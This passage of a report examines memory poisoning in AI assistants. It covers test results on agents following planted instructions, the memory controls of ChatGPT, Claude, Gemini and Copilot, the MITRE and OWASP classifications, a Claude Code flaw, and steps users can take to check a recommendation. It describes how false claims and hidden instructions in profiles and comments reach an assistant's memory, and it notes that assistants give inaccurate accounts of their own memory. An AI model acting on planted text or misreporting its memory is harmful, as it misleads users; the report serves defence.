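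| Memory system | Correct answers about the harmless conversations | Sequences in which the agent followed the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 76.9% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 75.0% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 70.2% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 65.2% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64.4% | 21.8% |

The two systems with the best recall were also the most vulnerable, perhaps because a thorough search finds planted remarks as well as the user's own. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, though, and Graphiti recalled more than Mem0 but was less vulnerable. Graphiti also completed the largest share of ordinary tasks, at 83%, compared with 70% for Letta.

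Dash and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from OpenClaw and Hermes and recommend, as the simplest first defence, stating precisely what an agent may store. For a consumer assistant, a rule to save only facts about the user would exclude Tarrant's claim without the assistant having to judge whether it was true. The rule would also keep the assistant from saving anything else about her, including her opening hours, which it would have to look up again.

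## Controls in current products and on social platforms

Claude does not limit its memory to facts about the user. Anthropic's help page lists the people and places in a user's work and life among the things Claude remembers, so it could remember a physiotherapist on a user's shortlist. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators cannot restrict what kinds of information Microsoft 365 Copilot stores in memory, so a company cannot limit it to facts about the user either. Users mostly have to rely on settings that let them inspect memories, delete them or switch memory off.

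Most of the evidence on these settings comes from vendors' help pages, which describe what a control should do but not how well it works. Outside checks are narrower. Pulipaka and colleagues confirmed that the live ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi websites could store claims planted in documents. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* shows readers how to use Claude's list of memories, which confirms that the list exists but not that it is complete.

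### What users can see

The table summarises what the vendors document. "Not described" means the memory help pages don't cover the point, so the product may still have the feature.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users see every memory? | No, the summary may omit details | Yes, according to Anthropic | They can see saved info; no list of details from past chats described | They can see saved memories; no list of inferred details described |
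| Does the assistant announce a new memory? | Not described | Only for sensitive topics | Not described | Yes, at least when the user asked for it |
| Does it show which memory or chat it used? | Often, under the reply | It cites past chats | It may show a general label | Not described |
| Can outside content feed memory? | Yes, from files and connected apps | Not described for web pages | Not described for web pages | Yes, from emails, chats and meeting transcripts on some business accounts |

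Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Copilot asks before saving a memory. According to the page on memory controls, Copilot asks the user before saving something that seems important, but another page, last updated in February 2026, describes it as saving key information automatically. Asking first gives the user a chance to reject a planted claim.

Google's help page doesn't mention a notice, but Gemini displayed one when Johann Rehberger planted a false memory in late 2024, so products may have controls that their documentation omits.

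ChatGPT has the most detailed documented way to trace a memory. A Sources list may appear below a reply and can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. In the example of Helen Tarrant, the fictional physiotherapist, the stored note left out the source of the running-club claim. The list might lead the user back to the chat in which ChatGPT attributed the claim to her profile. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor behind a response.

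Gemini's "Your saved info" label is less informative, and Google says the label sometimes appears by mistake. Claude links to past chats when it refers to them, but Anthropic doesn't describe a link from a saved topic to the chat or page it came from.

Claude also has a privacy setting that could block some planted claims. By default, it doesn't store sensitive topics such as the user's health or politics. If the user allows them, Claude displays a notice each time it saves one. The setting could stop a false memory that the user has diabetes or supports a particular tax, both of which Pulipaka and colleagues tested. It wouldn't stop a false preference for a brand of running shoe. Anthropic presents the setting as a privacy measure and doesn't report testing it against planted text.

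### Details inferred from past chats

A user can delete a false memory from the visible list and still get answers based on it, because assistants may also use old conversations. Products differ in how much of this their settings show.

ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details that seem less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. A note about a physiotherapist could easily seem less relevant than the user's job or family. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer may also be incomplete. An assistant's account of its own memory can also be wrong, as Gemini's mistaken reports of saved memories in the live tests show.

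Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears under a heading called Topics. But on paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, which has its own switch. If the user deletes the note about Tarrant but keeps the chat containing the shortlist, Claude could find the claim there again. The search would at least be visible in the conversation, with a citation to the old chat.

Gemini has separate settings for saved information and past chats. According to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, Google turned the past-chats setting on by default at launch, and users manage the chats themselves in their activity history. Google's help page explains how to edit saved information one entry at a time but doesn't describe a similar list of what Gemini has learned from past chats.

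Copilot administrators can see more than the documented user settings show. They can use Microsoft's compliance tools to search both saved memories and details inferred from chat history. According to the documentation, users can remove the inferred details by switching off personalisation based on chat history, deleting the relevant chats or asking an administrator. Employees who find nothing suspicious among their saved memories may therefore need an administrator's help to check the inferred details.

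### Outside content that feeds memory

The help pages for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't specify whether reading a web page during a chat can cause the assistant to save a memory. Two other features are designed to build memory from outside content.

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, summarises web pages that the user visits and uses the summaries to update its "browser memories". OpenAI deletes the page contents immediately after summarising them and deletes the summaries within seven days. It blocks summaries on some sensitive sites, such as adult sites, and filters other summaries for privacy. A privacy filter would be unlikely to remove Tarrant's claim about running clubs. If the user read her profile in Atlas, the claim might reach a browser memory without the user asking ChatGPT about her. This is an inference from the design, and OpenAI describes no such case.

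Users can view or archive browser memories, or switch the feature off. Deleting browsing history also deletes the associated memories, which helps when the user knows which page caused the problem.

Microsoft is introducing a similar feature for workplace communication. Copilot analyses emails, chats and meeting transcripts to build a memory of key highlights, according to itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice. Its first use is to improve answers to questions about people. Dishonest profiles contain false claims about people, and a notification email could bring a comment into a mailbox that Copilot analyses. However, the notice concerns private workplace data and doesn't mention social media notifications.

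Imported memories are another possible source of planted claims. Claude can import memories that the user has exported from a different assistant. If the export contains a planted claim, the new assistant might treat it as information from the user. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Deleting memories and using temporary chats

Every vendor offers a way to delete memories and a temporary chat that doesn't add new ones, but the settings differ in what data remains after someone uses them.

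| Assistant | Deleting an entry | Switching memory off | Does a temporary chat use existing memories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | From the summary or saved memories; the source chat needs separate deletion | Past chats remain | The user chooses before starting |
| Claude | Under Topics | Pausing keeps memories; resetting deletes them all | Not described |
| Gemini | Under Personal context | Separate switches for saved info and past chats | Not described |
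| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Individually or all at once | Saved memories remain but Copilot stops using them | No |

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source, so it could mislead a user who wants to remove a false memory. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps. Otherwise, the old chat could supply the claim again. Turning memory off and back on doesn't solve this, because ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that remain in the history.

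Turning off chat-history personalisation in Copilot deletes the details it has inferred about a user, but turning it back on within 30 days restores them, including any false ones. Deleting every chat that mentions a piece of information removes it from the chat-history details within seven days.

The consumer Copilot app has similar controls for saved memories. Microsoft says the app may also use those memories to personalise advertising, so a false preference could affect adverts as well as answers.

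A temporary chat is most useful as a precaution. A user who wants a summary of a comment thread can ask for it in a temporary chat, which should keep the commenters' claims out of later chats. In ChatGPT, saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one and ends this protection. A temporary chat also doesn't protect the user from false claims in the summary.

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling or purging stored memory when it is no longer needed. Clearing everything limits how long a planted claim can last, but it also deletes the accurate memories that make the feature useful.

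### Microsoft's safeguards and advice

Of the four companies, Microsoft gives the most direct account of its protections against memory poisoning, in the same post as its survey of "Summarize with AI" links. Microsoft lists four safeguards for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services:

- Prompt filtering detects and blocks known patterns of prompt injection.
- Content separation distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content.
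- Memory controls let users see and manage stored memories.
- Continuous monitoring looks for new patterns of attack.

The post gives no success rates for these controls. Prompt filtering and content separation should help more against commands than against ordinary false statements. The memory controls depend on the user recognising a false entry, which is easier with "always recommend this company" than with a plausible note about a physiotherapist.

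Microsoft also gives its customers' security teams queries that search emails and Teams messages for AI assistant links whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "authoritative". These queries can find promotional links like the ones Microsoft found, but they would miss a comment that an assistant reads on a web page, because no such link is involved. Tracing a false memory afterwards would also be hard, because Purview, Microsoft's compliance system, does not log Copilot's memory actions.

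It advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, and to be as cautious with links that open an AI assistant as with downloaded programs. It also advises them to look through the assistant's memories from time to time and delete any they don't remember creating.

The most relevant advice for social media is to be selective about what an assistant analyses. Microsoft warns that even trusted websites can contain injection attempts in comments, forums and user reviews. The advice is reasonable but hard to follow during a web search, because the assistant picks the pages and the user may never see the comments.

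### How MITRE and OWASP classify the threat

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue places memory poisoning under a broader technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), which it defines as manipulating the context that an agent's language model uses, to change its behaviour persistently. The technique has two variants. "Memory" (AML.T0080.000) covers changes that last into future chats, and "Thread" (AML.T0080.001) covers changes that last for the rest of one chat. "Thread" here means a chat with the assistant, so a planted Reddit comment could lead to either variant.

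MITRE's *Memory* says that attackers can insert memories through direct or indirect prompt injection. This describes a comment that tells an assistant to remember something, but it fits less well with a bio that simply makes a false claim. An organisation that uses the catalogue as a checklist might test for such instructions and overlook false claims.

MITRE recommends a mitigation called Memory Hardening. According to a copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, its measures include outside validation before an agent updates its memory, checks on retrieved memories before the agent acts, memory monitoring, and a process for repairing memory. Validation before storage would have the best chance of keeping the claim in Tarrant's bio out of the agent's memory, but it would require someone to find out whom the running clubs recommend.

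OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its list of the ten main risks for AI agents. OWASP (2025) cites an attack on Gemini's memory as an example. The category's co-lead, who works at Cisco, argues in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that memory deserves the same scrutiny as passwords and running code.

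Cisco found a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let malicious text from a software project reach the agent's persistent memory and standing instructions. This happened after a user copied the project and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing components. The text could then affect unrelated projects, even after a restart. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from the agent's system prompt, the instructions that a model treats as most authoritative.

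In this rare case, outsiders found a memory weakness and the vendor changed how the product loads memories. The case doesn't show how the ordinary Claude app handles comments, because the attack was on Claude Code, a different product, and involved installing software. The fix also gave the stored memory less authority but didn't prevent the agent from storing it.

OWASP's recommendations are mainly for developers. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists defences such as checking content before storing it, scoring its provenance and letting unverified entries expire. OWASP also has an open-source tool, Agent Memory Guard, that screens everything an agent writes to or reads from memory, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Developers can add it to their agents, but people who use ChatGPT or Gemini have to rely on whatever protections OpenAI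 or Google has built in.

### What social platforms can control

Social platforms could stop some planted text before any assistant reads it. Removing invisible characters from bios and comments would make it harder to hide instructions from human visitors, but it would not affect visible false claims. Most visitors don't see image descriptions either, but these tell blind users what a picture contains, so platforms would have to check them rather than remove them.

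Checks need to cover every field that an assistant can read. X's ban on links in promoted posts failed partly because X apparently did not scan the metadata field whose contents Grok repeated.

Comment moderation can remove a planted claim from the page, but not from the memory of an assistant that has already read it. It also works best when readers recognise the problem. They may report an order addressed to an AI because it looks odd, but are less likely to report a false recommendation that looks like an ordinary opinion. Replies that question the claim may help. In the experiments on the copy of Moltbook, a single comment expressing doubt greatly reduced the influence of a false post, so a platform that collapses replies that disagree could make a planted claim more convincing to an assistant.

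Platforms can also restrict automated access with login walls and crawling rules. These may stop an outside assistant from fetching a profile, but they don't affect a browser agent in the user's logged-in session, the platform's own assistant, or an assistant that reads a comment quoted in a notification email.

A platform that lets assistants connect directly could label each piece of text with its author. The assistant could then distinguish the page owner's words from a commenter's. This would address the loss of attribution when the assistant reads the page, but the component that writes to memory could still drop the label later.

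### Checking a suspicious recommendation

Suppose an assistant recommends Helen Tarrant for a sore knee because the running clubs use her, and the user wonders where that came from. The user can investigate in four steps:

1. Ask the assistant why it recommends her and what sources it has. Microsoft suggests this because the answer may reveal whether the recommendation has a legitimate basis. Any sources or citations below the reply are worth opening too.
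2. Look through the stored memories for her name, her clinic and related subjects such as knee injuries. It helps to make a note of the entry and the chat it came from before deleting anything.
3. Delete the entry, the chat that produced it and any other copies. In ChatGPT, the change may take time to reach every part of the system.
4. Ask the original question again without memory, in the same words. In ChatGPT, this means a temporary chat with "Unpersonalized" selected, and in Microsoft 365 Copilot an ordinary temporary chat. In Claude, the user can pause memory and switch off the search of past chats. In Gemini, the user can switch off both saved information and past chats, and disconnect any apps that personalise answers.

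Claude and Gemini need the extra settings because their vendors' descriptions of temporary chats say only that the chat won't affect later ones, not that the assistant ignores existing memories.

The assistant's explanation in the first step may be wrong, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer, or repeat the false memory as if it were evidence. The second step can miss details inferred from past chats, as well as notes whose wording looks harmless.

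Repeating the question only once can also mislead, because assistants give different answers to the same question. Suppose the assistant would recommend Tarrant 80% of the time with the false memory and 30% of the time without it. If the user asks once without the memory and the assistant still recommends her, the user might conclude that the memory had no effect. Over five attempts each way, the assistant would recommend her about four times with the memory and once or twice without it, a difference that is easier to notice. The user has to make the attempts with the memory before deleting the entry.

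Even a clear difference between answers with and without memory doesn't prove that anyone planted a memory. Without memory, the assistant also lacks true details, such as the user's neighbourhood, and may recommend a different clinic as a result. It may also search the web, read Tarrant's bio again and repeat the false claim, and the user might take this as independent confirmation. The consumer Copilot app lets users switch off web search, which helps show whether a claim came from memory or the web.

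The user can avoid most of these problems by checking the claim outside the assistant. For example, one of the running clubs could quickly confirm whether it sends injured runners to Tarrant. But the user is unlikely to check unless they doubt the recommendation, and a well-chosen false memory gives them little reason to doubt it.
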